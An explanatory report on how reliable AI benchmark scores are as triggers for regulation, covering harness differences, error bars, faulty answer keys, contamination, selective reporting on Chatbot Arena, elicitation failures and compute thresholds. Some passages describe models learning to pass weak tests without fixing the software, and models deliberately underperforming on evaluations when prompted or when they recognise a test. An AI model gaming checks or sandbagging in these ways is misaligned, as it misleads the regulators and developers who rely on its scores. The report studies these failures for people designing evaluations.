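All the programs used the same MMLU questions, but LLaMA-65B scored about 15 points lower under EleutherAI's method, and Falcon-40B went from last of the three models to first. EleutherAI's developers later changed their program to match the original. Using the same method makes scores comparable, but it doesn't prove that the original method was best. Hugging Face pointed out that limiting the model to four letters may give weak models too much help.

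Programs that read longer replies can also fail to recognise a correct answer in the wrong format. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) measures how much of a model's apparent weakness comes from failing to follow the required layout. The effect of the text placed around a task ranged from almost zero to large enough to dominate the average score. Putting the right answer in the wrong place does not show that a model lacks the knowledge, though a regulator may reasonably want models to follow layout instructions too.

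### Averaging and chance

A tester who repeats the whole run will get a slightly different score. In *What a benchmark score actually measures*, the testing company LayerLens reports running one model twice with the same harness on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real software, and getting 70.6% and 72.8%. Averaging several runs reduces this variation, but developers average differently. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Anthropic averaged 5 runs on this benchmark for Claude Opus 4.5, 25 for Opus 4.6 and 5 again for Opus 4.7. Anthropic also turned reasoning on for Opus 4.6, after testing the Claude 4 models without it. OpenAI used only 477 of the benchmark's tasks, so its scores were not strictly comparable with Anthropic's.

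Averaging repeated runs doesn't remove differences that testing methods can cause. Anthropic reported a score of 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. Epoch AI ran the test 16 times and got an average of 55%, plus or minus 3 points. Epoch AI thinks the settings were responsible, but couldn't identify the exact cause because testers often don't publish their prompts or their temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The Decoder reports that four popular testing programs used different prompts and temperatures for this benchmark. A ten-point gap seems unusual, however. When Epoch AI later compared GPQA scores for leading models released between 2023 and 2025, it found that most developers' figures closely matched its own.

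Chance also enters through the choice of questions, since a different set of equally hard questions would have produced a different score. If a model gets a proportion p of n independent questions right, the standard error of its score is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so for a model that scores 80%:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 198) ≈ 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

The usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, here from about 74% to 86%. MMLU has so many more questions that a score of 86% has a standard error of only about 0.3 points. Chance therefore matters much less on MMLU than the test method. Changing the method moved GPT-4's score by 3 points and LLaMA-65B's by 15.

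A law could avoid this uncertainty by naming the exact 198 questions and using only the score on them, but it would then regulate performance on those questions rather than the skill they were supposed to measure.

When two models take the same test, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends comparing their results question by question instead of comparing only their totals. If model A gets ten more of the 198 questions right than model B, it leads by about 5 points. If A alone solved 15 questions and B alone solved 5, the standard error of that lead is about 2.2 points, and the lead is unlikely to be luck. If A alone solved 30 and B alone solved 20, the standard error is about 3.6 points, and the lead could easily be luck. A table of total scores would not show this difference, because the totals are the same in both cases.

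Miller also recommends asking each question several times and averaging the answers. In his example of a 198-question test, one answer per question is enough to detect a true difference of 13.2 points 80% of the time. Ten answers per question reduce the detectable difference to 7.5 points. Detecting a difference of 3 points would take nearly 1,000 questions, even if there were no randomness in the answers. He advises against lowering the temperature to make results look steadier, because this changes the behaviour the tester wants to measure.

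The standard error needs a further adjustment when questions are related. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all ten questions about it wrong, so those questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, this adjustment made the standard error about three times as large.

### Mistakes in the test

Careful averaging cannot correct errors in a benchmark's answer key. A notice dated 11 May 2026 on the page for Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems. The corrected version, released on 12 June, addressed errors in 42% of problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. systems-analysis.ru reports that Epoch AI corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Expert mathematicians had written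 and checked these problems, so less specialised benchmarks are unlikely to be free of mistakes.

Faulty problems limit the highest score a model can get. Epoch AI puts the error rate at 40% in the original Tier 4, the hardest part of the benchmark. If a correct answer to a faulty problem earns no credit, even a perfect mathematician would score 60%. When Epoch AI uses the old results in its index of capabilities, it rescales them to correct for the faulty problems, so a score of 30% on the original Tier 4 becomes 50%.

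Correcting the errors in FrontierMath raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Mistakes in a test therefore matter more for a rule with a fixed pass mark than for a rule that compares a model with a named rival. An unchanged model could have scored below a 50% pass mark in May and above it in June. A comparison with GPT-4 would have changed less, but only if the regulator could still run GPT-4 on the corrected problems.

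## How can a score rise without the model becoming more capable?

Benchmarks are useful because more capable models tend to score higher on them. Goodhart's law holds that a statistical pattern like this tends to break down once people put pressure on it to control something. A developer that wants to advertise first place puts pressure on the score, and a law that attached duties to the score would too.

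A score can rise in four ways without the model becoming more capable, and none of them requires anyone to intend to cheat. The test questions can get into the training data, the model can earn credit through a flaw in the scoring, and the developer can report only the best of many attempts or tune the model to the judges' preferences.

### Test questions in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. It can easily happen by accident, because developers train models on text from the internet, where people post and discuss benchmark questions. Developers often remove passages that share long strings of words with a known test, but this can miss reworded questions.

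One way to measure the effect is to write new questions that no model has seen and are as hard as the old ones. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Their employer, the data company Scale AI, had people write a new set of 1,205 problems called GSM1k. The writers saw three GSM8k problems at a time and, without help from a language model, wrote new ones that needed a similar number of steps.

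The comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, so Zhang and colleagues checked this. When 19 people tried to pick out one new problem from among four old ones, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems in 15 minutes, compared with 4.36 new ones, so the new problems were, if anything, slightly easier. Two older language models that had not been trained on GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

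Even so, some models were up to 8% less accurate on the new problems. Nearly all the models in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them, while the leading models, including those from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop. The affected models had done more than memorise answers. Phi-2's accuracy fell by 6%, but it still solved more than half of the new problems, so its old score overstated a real ability.

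Leaked questions were probably only part of the cause. A model usually assigns a high probability to text it has memorised, so Zhang and colleagues compared the probability each model gave to the GSM8k questions with its drop in score on the new ones. The two were only loosely related. One of the models with the largest drops gave the old questions a fairly low probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, which may have passed on information about the right answers. The Llemma models had a few GSM8k problems in their training data but showed almost no drop. Developers can also inflate a score, Zhang and colleagues suggest, by collecting training material that resembles the test or by keeping whichever version of a model does best on it, and a rule against training on the test questions would not prevent either practice.

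Leading models did well on GSM1k, but they had clearly seen some of the material in a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Verified. It has 500 problems from public software projects. For each one, the model gets a description of a fault and the code from before programmers fixed it. The model then writes its own fix, and hidden tests check it. OpenAI created this version of the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision.

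For each problem, OpenAI had GPT-5 spend 15 turns trying to get versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what they remembered. All three reproduced some of the original repairs or exact details of the tasks. In one case, Gemini did this when given only the problem's identification code. This is strong evidence that the models had seen some of the problems during training, but it doesn't show how much that raised their scores.

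The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* notes that OpenAI may have had a strategic motive, since a contaminated test can make its rivals look better than they are. This is a fair reason for caution, though OpenAI also reported contamination in its own model.

### Faults in the scoring

OpenAI also checked whether SWE-bench Verified marked repairs correctly. It chose 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). By their count, at least 16% of the whole benchmark is faulty.

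Most of the faulty tests rejected good repairs. In 35.5% of the problems that OpenAI reviewed, the tests required details that the description didn't. One test required a function called "get_annotation", a name the description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

Faults like these lower the score of a model that relies only on the description, but a model that has memorized the original repair can pass anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the setting had been added to the software in about version 4.1, and included it. A better programmer who hadn't seen the later version would probably have failed.

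OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark on which it had found less contamination. In July 2026, after a similar audit, it withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Software agents investigated these, and a researcher, who made the final decision, judged 200 to be broken. Five engineers also reviewed each suspicious task and judged 249 to be broken.

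This time the reviewers also found tests that checked too little, so a model could pass with an incomplete repair. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent review.

The scores suggest that models were getting credit for broken tasks. The best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks were broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would have scored 70%. The best model must therefore have gained at least 10.3 percentage points from broken tasks, which means it passed at least about a third of them. Some of those repairs may have been good. Others may have passed because the tests were weak, or because the model guessed or remembered an unstated requirement. The overall score doesn't distinguish between these cases.

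A developer can benefit from a fault in the tests without knowing about it. If training rewards a model whenever its repair passes the tests, a partial repair that passes earns the same reward as a complete one. The model can then learn to pass the tests without learning to fix the software.

Benchmarks for agents, which carry out a task through a series of actions, have an additional problem because the scoring program may have to judge each step. In October 2026, Arena, a company that ranks AI models, corrected its score for how well agents dealt with failed commands. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, the old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty searches as failures, and missed some real errors when an agent had linked several commands together. An agent that often linked commands could therefore have looked more reliable than it was. Arena now uses a language model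 to decide which commands failed, which should be more accurate, although the model can also make mistakes.

### Reporting the best of many tries

Arena, formerly LMArena, is best known for Chatbot Arena, where visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena uses the votes to give each model a rating, much like a chess player's. Visitors keep asking new questions, so there is no fixed set of answers to leak. But a developer can still inflate a model's rating by testing many versions of it and publishing only the best one.

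*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million votes on 243 models. It found that Meta privately tested 27 variants on the site in March 2025, shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Google tested ten variants between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none. The study discloses a potential conflict of interest, as several of its authors worked for Cohere, an AI company with its own models on the site.

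Private testing would inflate the published rating even if all 27 variants were equally good. Suppose that each has a true rating of 1,200 and that Chatbot Arena measures it with a random error, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A single variant is as likely to get a rating that is too low as one that is too high, and the chance that its rating is more than 20 points too high is only about 2.3%. With 27 variants, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is:

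1 − 0.977^27 ≈ 0.46, or 46%.

If a developer tests 27 variants that all have a true rating of 1,200, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest measured rating will on average be about two standard deviations too high, at 1,220. The chance that none of the variants is rated too high is one in 2^27, or about one in 134 million. The developer may sincerely believe that it has found its best model, so this bias doesn't require an intention to mislead. It arises whenever someone picks a winner by its measured score and then reports that score as the winner's ability.

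An error of 10 points is realistic. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, roughly what a standard deviation of 10 would produce. Four other models ranked between the two copies. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them, though some of that gap may reflect people actually preferring one version's answers.

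The simulations in *The Leaderboard Illusion* are less convincing. The paper reports a gain of about 100 points from testing ten variants in one place, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. If the variants were equally good, the error in their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. Both are much larger than the error in the experiment with identical copies. The simulated variants may have differed in quality, but then part of the gain would come from finding a model that voters actually preferred.

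LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* similarly criticizes the researchers for choosing the spread of ratings arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that a developer that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes would gain only about 11 points. This implies a standard deviation of about 5, which would give Meta's 27 variants an advantage of about 10 points instead of 20. LMArena therefore accepts that the bias exists but disputes its size.

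LMArena also objected that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their ratings could easily be chance. That is correct, but a developer that keeps only its highest result benefits from such chance differences. LMArena's better argument is that the bias shrinks as people vote on the released model. For example, if 3,000 new votes join 3,000 old ones, an 11-point gain from luck should fall to about 5.5 points. LMArena denied giving large companies special treatment, saying that its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025.

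Arena now treats a rating based on pre-release votes as preliminary until enough new votes come in, under a policy updated on 30 April 2026. Developers may still test several variants and, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, receive the results privately. New votes can therefore correct the winner's rating without revealing how the other 26 variants did. When the dispute began, Willison complained that LMArena's reply had skipped over the issue of private results. He argued that letting companies hide their weaker results encourages them to game the ranking and withholds useful information about how good they are at building models.

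### Tuning the model to the judge's taste

Meta promoted the April 2025 launch of its Llama 4 Maverick model with an experimental version that differed from the one it released. The experimental version ranked second on Chatbot Arena. The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests. The model's answers tended to be long, with plenty of formatting and emojis. LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was "a customized model to optimize for human preference".

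The fall from second to 32nd exaggerates the difference somewhat, because many models had nearly the same rating, so a few points could move a model several places. Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* is more favourable, ranking Maverick 15th of 101 models at its release on an index that combines many benchmarks. But the two lists included different models, so the positions aren't directly comparable.

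Meta deliberately customised the experimental model, but people disagree about whether it meant to mislead anyone. Ahmad Al-Dahle, its head of generative AI, denied that Meta had trained its models on test sets. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

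A developer can also tune a model to the judges' taste, without building a special version for the test, by training it on people's votes. These votes reflect preferences about style as well as accuracy. Singh and colleagues trained models on the same amount of material but varied how much of it came from Chatbot Arena. When the share rose from none to 70%, the model's win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little improvement on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses a language model as its judge, so the result doesn't prove that the model would gain as much with human voters.

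Judges can prefer an answer for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. On Chatbot Arena, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, according to Arena's *Sentiment Control*.

Arena tries to correct for these preferences statistically. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, used the votes to estimate how much an answer gains from its length, headings, bold text and lists. They then estimated what each model's rating would be if the style of the answers had been the same. If one answer has a tokens (words or parts of words) and the other has b, they measure the difference in length as:

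(a − b) / (a + b)

An extra 20 tokens counts for more on this measure when the answers are short. The difference between 40 and 20 tokens is 0.33, while the difference between 520 and 500 is 0.02.

Length had the largest effect. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) also corrected for length, in a test that uses a language model as its judge. This raised the correlation between the test's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98.

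The same kind of correction moved the experimental Maverick from second place to fifth. When Arena also corrected for emojis and tone, Maverick fell further, as did Grok-3, while the more restrained Claude 3.7 rose. The released version of Maverick came 32nd, far below even the corrected fifth place. A correction can remove only the effects of features that someone has thought to measure. It may also remove too much, because an answer can be long for a good reason, such as explaining each step of a calculation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis can't separate these effects completely.

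According to The Decoder, LMArena also argued that it is good if testing helps developers build models that millions of people prefer. That makes sense for someone choosing a chatbot, who may reasonably want a friendly one. But a regulator who wants to know whether a model is more powerful than GPT-4 shouldn't rate it higher because it uses emojis.

### What the remedies cost

Testers can reduce contamination by keeping their questions private. Zhang and colleagues initially kept GSM1k private, but they had to send the questions to companies such as OpenAI to test those companies' models. The researchers thought the companies probably wouldn't train on the questions, and held back a few extra problems in case they did. They promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, or earlier if three unrelated open models reached 95% on it.

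Private questions are harder for outsiders to check. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Pro's public tasks because it could read the tasks and run their tests. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) examines the risks of relying on organisations, including Scale AI, that hide some or all of their testing methods. These risks would be more serious if a score had legal consequences. A company that disputed its result would want to see the questions, but the regulator couldn't then safely use them to test the company's next model.

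Writing fresh questions for each round of testing avoids this problem, but it takes a lot of work. GSM1k began with 2,108 problems, of which 1,419 passed a check in which someone else solved them independently. A quality review and a final selection to match the old test reduced these to 1,205, or 57% of the original number. These were school arithmetic problems, and questions that challenge current models require much more expertise. For one of its tests, OpenAI has professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers mark the answers, an approach it calls "resource-intensive".

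Fresh questions also make it harder to compare new models with old ones such as GPT-4, which would have to be retested on them. A fixed pass mark avoids the retesting, but if the new questions are slightly easier, as they may have been in GSM1k, more models will pass without being more capable.

Independent testing is the best protection against selective reporting if the tester chooses the settings in advance, tests the version the public will get and publishes every result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, describes how it runs all models with the same setup. The tester has to pay for staff and computing time, and a single setup can put some models at a disadvantage, as OpenAI argued about ARC-AGI-3. Independence also doesn't fix a bad test. The center uses the same 731 public tasks that OpenAI audited, so its scores include the broken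 ones.

Singh and colleagues propose an easier remedy for Chatbot Arena, which is to publish the results of all private tests permanently and limit each developer to about three variants at a time. The burden would fall mostly on developers, because their rivals would learn how their unreleased models had performed. The limit on variants would reduce the bias but not eliminate it. With the 10-point error used above, the best of three equally good variants would still score about 8 points too high on average.

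Someone has to check a test's questions and scoring, no matter who runs it. For OpenAI's two audits, software engineers did at least 2,258 individual reviews, counting six for each of 138 problems and five for each of 286. The engineers and the agent review still disagreed on SWE-bench Pro, where the engineers counted 49 more broken tasks.

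## Why does a low score prove less than a high one?

If a model solves a problem without having seen the answer or exploited a fault in the test, it has the ability to solve that problem. Failure may mean that the model lacks the ability, but the tester may also have worded the question badly, stopped the model too early or misread its answer. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, therefore argue that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) describes this argument as "a commonplace" among people who test AI. Researchers call the effort to get the best performance from a model "elicitation", and nobody has a principled way to tell when it is complete.

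Agents can fail for even more reasons. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) lists refusals on policy grounds, website checks that block bots, and computer system failures. A tester can fix these by hand in a small study, but not across hundreds of tasks.

A failure is still evidence, and better elicitation makes it stronger. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some capability. If the test detects the capability in 90% of the models that have it, a failure reduces that chance to about 9%. If the test detects it in only 30% of them, a failure reduces the chance to about 41%. In general, if p is the chance before the test and e is the test's detection rate, the chance after a failure is:

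p(1 − e) / (1 − pe)

A genuine success raises the chance to 100% in both cases. But the regulator doesn't know e. If a law exempts models with low scores, poor elicitation makes an exemption more likely.

### How DeepSeek-R1 came 31st out of 33

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025), written for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, suggests using benchmark scores to identify these models. As a demonstration, the researchers ran 33 models on four benchmarks and combined each model's results into one score.

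DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came 31st. It ranked below Llama-2-7b, a small model from 2023, while DeepSeek's own V3 came fifth. R1's results were also far below those in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's technical report:

| | Joint Research Centre study | DeepSeek's report |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 49.9% | 84.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 7.1% | 71.5% |

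Hobbhahn and colleagues explain that R1 "constantly runs out of tokens" before it submits an answer. R1 reasons at length, and in the first stage of its reinforcement learning DeepSeek let it write up to 32,768 tokens per answer. R1's score of 7.1% on GPQA Diamond is about 14 correct answers out of 198, whereas guessing among the four options would give about 50. If R1 was as accurate on the questions it finished as in DeepSeek's own test, it finished only about one in ten.

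The study describes the table as a proof of concept with "many known failures". It says that R1's elicitation "was broken" and that there may be other such cases. QwQ-32B-Preview, another reasoning model, is probably one. It scored 80.5% on the programming benchmark HumanEval but 2.7% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%.

The table also lists a score that is hard to believe: 73.3% for Llama-2-7b on a set of difficult mathematics problems, slightly above OpenAI's o1-preview. Hobbhahn and colleagues filled a few gaps in the table with statistical estimates, and this score may be one of them. A high score can establish a lower bound on a model's ability only if the model actually achieved that score when tested.

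In *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025), which tested models on problems about family relationships, some of R1's answers to the larger problems also broke off before the end and scored zero. The paper attributes this to a limit built into the model. If that is right, ordinary users would run into the same limit, so these zeros reflect a real limitation of R1, unlike zeros caused by a limit the tester set.

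Mistakes like these could have legal consequences. To save money, Hobbhahn and colleagues suggest testing models in stages. In their illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro does not count as having high-impact capabilities and needs no further tests. R1 would have fallen below that cutoff with the study's score of 49.9%, but not with DeepSeek's 84.0%. Because testing would have stopped there, no later test could have revealed the mistake.

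### What better elicitation has revealed

Early evidence came from CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests that Meta published in 2024. Meta's researchers concluded from the low scores that language models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defence. They had required models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security team Project Zero, let the same models write out their reasoning and use suitable tools. On one group of tests, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.05 out of 1 to 0.71, and to 1.00 when it had ten attempts. Extra attempts alone do not explain the gain, since 20 attempts with the original prompt produced only 0.20.

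GPT-3.5 Turbo barely improved, from 0.02 to 0.04 on a single attempt, possibly because of the prompt rather than a real limit of the model. Glazunov and Brand noticed that their prompt didn't fully explain the task, and this seemed to hold back smaller models. When they added one sentence of explanation, the score of another small model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72 over 20 attempts. They expected GPT-3.5 Turbo to improve similarly.

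Gains are often much smaller. METR (2024), a nonprofit that tests AI models, tested several versions of GPT-4 on 195 tasks that required a series of actions. The original version, before OpenAI trained it to follow instructions, completed 5%, and the June 2023 version completed 30%. That gain is as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best setup. However, OpenAI's extra training changed the model itself, so the gain shows how much a developer can add after the main training run, not how much a tester missed.

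METR then left the June version unchanged but gave it better tools and prompts, and had a second model choose the best of eight possible actions at each step. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, which was not statistically significant. METR took this as tentative evidence that it is hard to improve a model's performance dramatically after its developer has trained it well for such tasks. It was easier to make a model look worse. Two publicly available agent programs performed noticeably worse than METR's simplest one with the same model.

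Newer models gain more, especially when they have more tokens to work with. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested this on cyber tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that about 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate, and newer models benefited more than older ones.

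AISI gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million, enough to cross a danger threshold. The example shows how many tokens evaluators can need to be certain about a model's abilities. Going from 2 million to 50 million tokens takes about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 points. At that rate, another 25 points would require 25 times as many tokens again, or 1.25 billion per attempt.

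AISI later measured the length of task that a model can complete 80% of the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million increased this length from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours for one recent model, and from roughly 2 hours to 14 for the best models. Longer tasks need more tokens, so a fixed limit cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed a simulated attack that would take an expert about 20 hours until it had at least 30 million tokens. If a regulator is worried about long, difficult attacks, a test with a low limit will miss a model's ability to carry them out.

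In other subjects, a higher limit sometimes makes almost no difference. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared scores at the usual limits with scores at much higher ones, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
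| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and varied widely between models. The method also favours high token limits. Models could submit up to 999 answers to each question, and on most benchmarks one correct answer earned full credit even if the model later gave a different one. More tokens could therefore raise a score but never lower it. In half the runs, the models also received feedback on whether each answer was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the gain was 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 without it. An attacker can often get the same feedback by seeing whether an attack has worked.

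A regulator can make a low score more informative by raising the limit until the score stops improving. AISI is working on a "minimum informative budget" of this kind. McFadyen and colleagues caution that even a score that has levelled off may rise with different tools.

Barnett and Thiergart suggest a more practical standard for misuse, in which testers must get more out of a model than any attacker could. Testers can have an advantage if the developer gives them a version without safety training and lets them train it further. But they lose much of that advantage if the model's parameters are public or stolen, and they may never match a well-funded government. The standard also doesn't cover a model that acts on its own and uses abilities nobody has managed to elicit.

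### When a developer wants a low score

A developer selling a model usually wants a high score, but a legal threshold can give it a reason to want a low one. In the EU, models with high-impact capabilities are classed as having "systemic risk" and face stricter testing and oversight. Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, expects this label to have "substantial economic and operational consequences".

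The incentive to score low is strongest just above the line. Suppose that the extra duties cost a company €5 million and that each point on the test is worth €1 million in sales. A company whose model would honestly score three points above the line gains about €2 million by scoring just below it. At ten points above, the company would lose more in sales than it saved on the duties. More generally, if the duties cost K and each point is worth v, scoring low is profitable when the honest result is less than K/v points above the line. A company already below the line has no reason to look for a better prompt or raise the token limit, and can save money by doing neither.

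Hobbhahn and colleagues distinguish making a model worse at the tests from running the tests in a way that hides what it can do. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model might also recognise a test and underperform without its developer's knowledge. AISI found that models can sometimes underperform deliberately when prompted to, but had no evidence yet that they do so spontaneously.

### Would the countermeasures work?

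Hobbhahn and colleagues would have the regulator specify how to run each test. For the question-and-answer benchmarks, they require step-by-step reasoning, no worked examples, a temperature of 1 and a set number of runs. They think this makes it unlikely that a developer could hide a model's abilities on these tests. The procedure rules out many tricks, but it doesn't say how high the token limit must be, so a developer could follow it exactly and still repeat the R1 failure. The regulator could easily fix this by setting a generous limit and requiring developers to report how many answers were unfinished.

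For agents, the proposal calls for only a few basic tools, on the grounds that the regulator needs to compare models rather than find their best performance. But R1's 31st place shows that poor elicitation can also distort a comparison. Hobbhahn and colleagues concede that deliberately poor testing might be easier with agents.

Concern for reputation should discourage developers from aiming for a low score, since customers may take one as a sign of a bad model. But a developer can report one score to the regulator and advertise a higher one from a different setup. Customers may also ignore the official tests if they are old. Hobbhahn and colleagues already suspected that HumanEval no longer separated the best models. Reputation is more useful as a source of evidence than as a deterrent, because it gives developers a reason to publish high scores. Anyone who compared R1's 49.9% with the 84.0%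 that DeepSeek had published would have known that something was wrong. A law could therefore require developers to submit their best published score and explain any large difference.

The proposal forbids training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower the score, and relies on statistical analysis or whistleblowers to catch offenders. The regulator could write new questions of equal difficulty, as Scale AI did for school arithmetic. A model that does much worse on the public questions than on the new ones would look suspicious. This comparison wouldn't catch a developer that made its model worse at the whole subject, although that would make the model harder to sell.

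A whistleblower can reveal an order to aim for a low score. But often there will be no such order, because a team can keep a low token limit to save money and never test a higher one. The proposal also doesn't explain how the law would protect employees who came forward.

If the regulator gets a substantially better score using the methods the developer claimed to have used, the regulator's score takes precedence. This is the strongest of the countermeasures because one legitimate success shows that the model has the capability, so the regulator doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated.

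But the words "the same methods" weaken it considerably. If a developer openly declares a low token limit, a regulator using the same limit will get the same low score. The regulator would have to be free to use any method that a user or attacker could reasonably be expected to try. Developers would then find it harder to plan, because a model could cross the threshold months after its release if someone found a better way to run it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* estimates that some improvements made after training raise capability as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would, at less than 1% of the cost.

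The regulator would also need access to the model and enough money to test it properly. AISI's attempts with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, so five attempts at each of the 71 tasks in its cyber suite would cost about $3,550, plus staff time. That is cheap for a government, but Hobbhahn and colleagues, who want to spare developers unnecessary expense, suggest that a benchmark may be too expensive if it costs more than $1,000 to run. A limit that low could rule out the long tests needed to measure what current models can do.

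## Why did lawmakers choose training compute, and how is it counted?

A capability test needs a finished model and a tester who can draw out its best performance. Developers can estimate training compute without either, before training starts. Compute is also a single number, so one model can't score higher than another on some parts and lower on others.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is currently the best way to choose which models a regulator should examine more closely, but they don't think it shows how dangerous those models are.

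### The case for compute

Their most important reason, which they say may also be the most controversial, is that training compute tracks capability. Researchers have found regular curves, called scaling laws, that link a model's training compute to its loss. OpenAI used one to predict the loss of GPT-4. Models with a lower loss tend to do better on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it. People also rely on it more, which makes its mistakes more serious.

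This argument links compute to loss, loss to capability, and capability to risk, and none of the three links is perfect. If each had a correlation of 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match, and their errors were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5. The link between capability and risk is probably the weakest, because risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk".

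Lawmakers also had practical reasons. Training a leading model can take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers carefully estimate the compute beforehand. A law can therefore require precautions during training, such as protecting the model from theft. The companies that rent out the chips can also check how much compute a customer has used without seeing the customer's data or model design.

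Training compute is harder to manipulate than a benchmark score. A developer can make a capable model fail a test on purpose and still sell it, but a developer that cuts training compute without improving its methods gets a weaker model. Better methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Heim and Koessler regard this as ordinary progress, not evasion, but a fixed threshold will still miss the resulting model.

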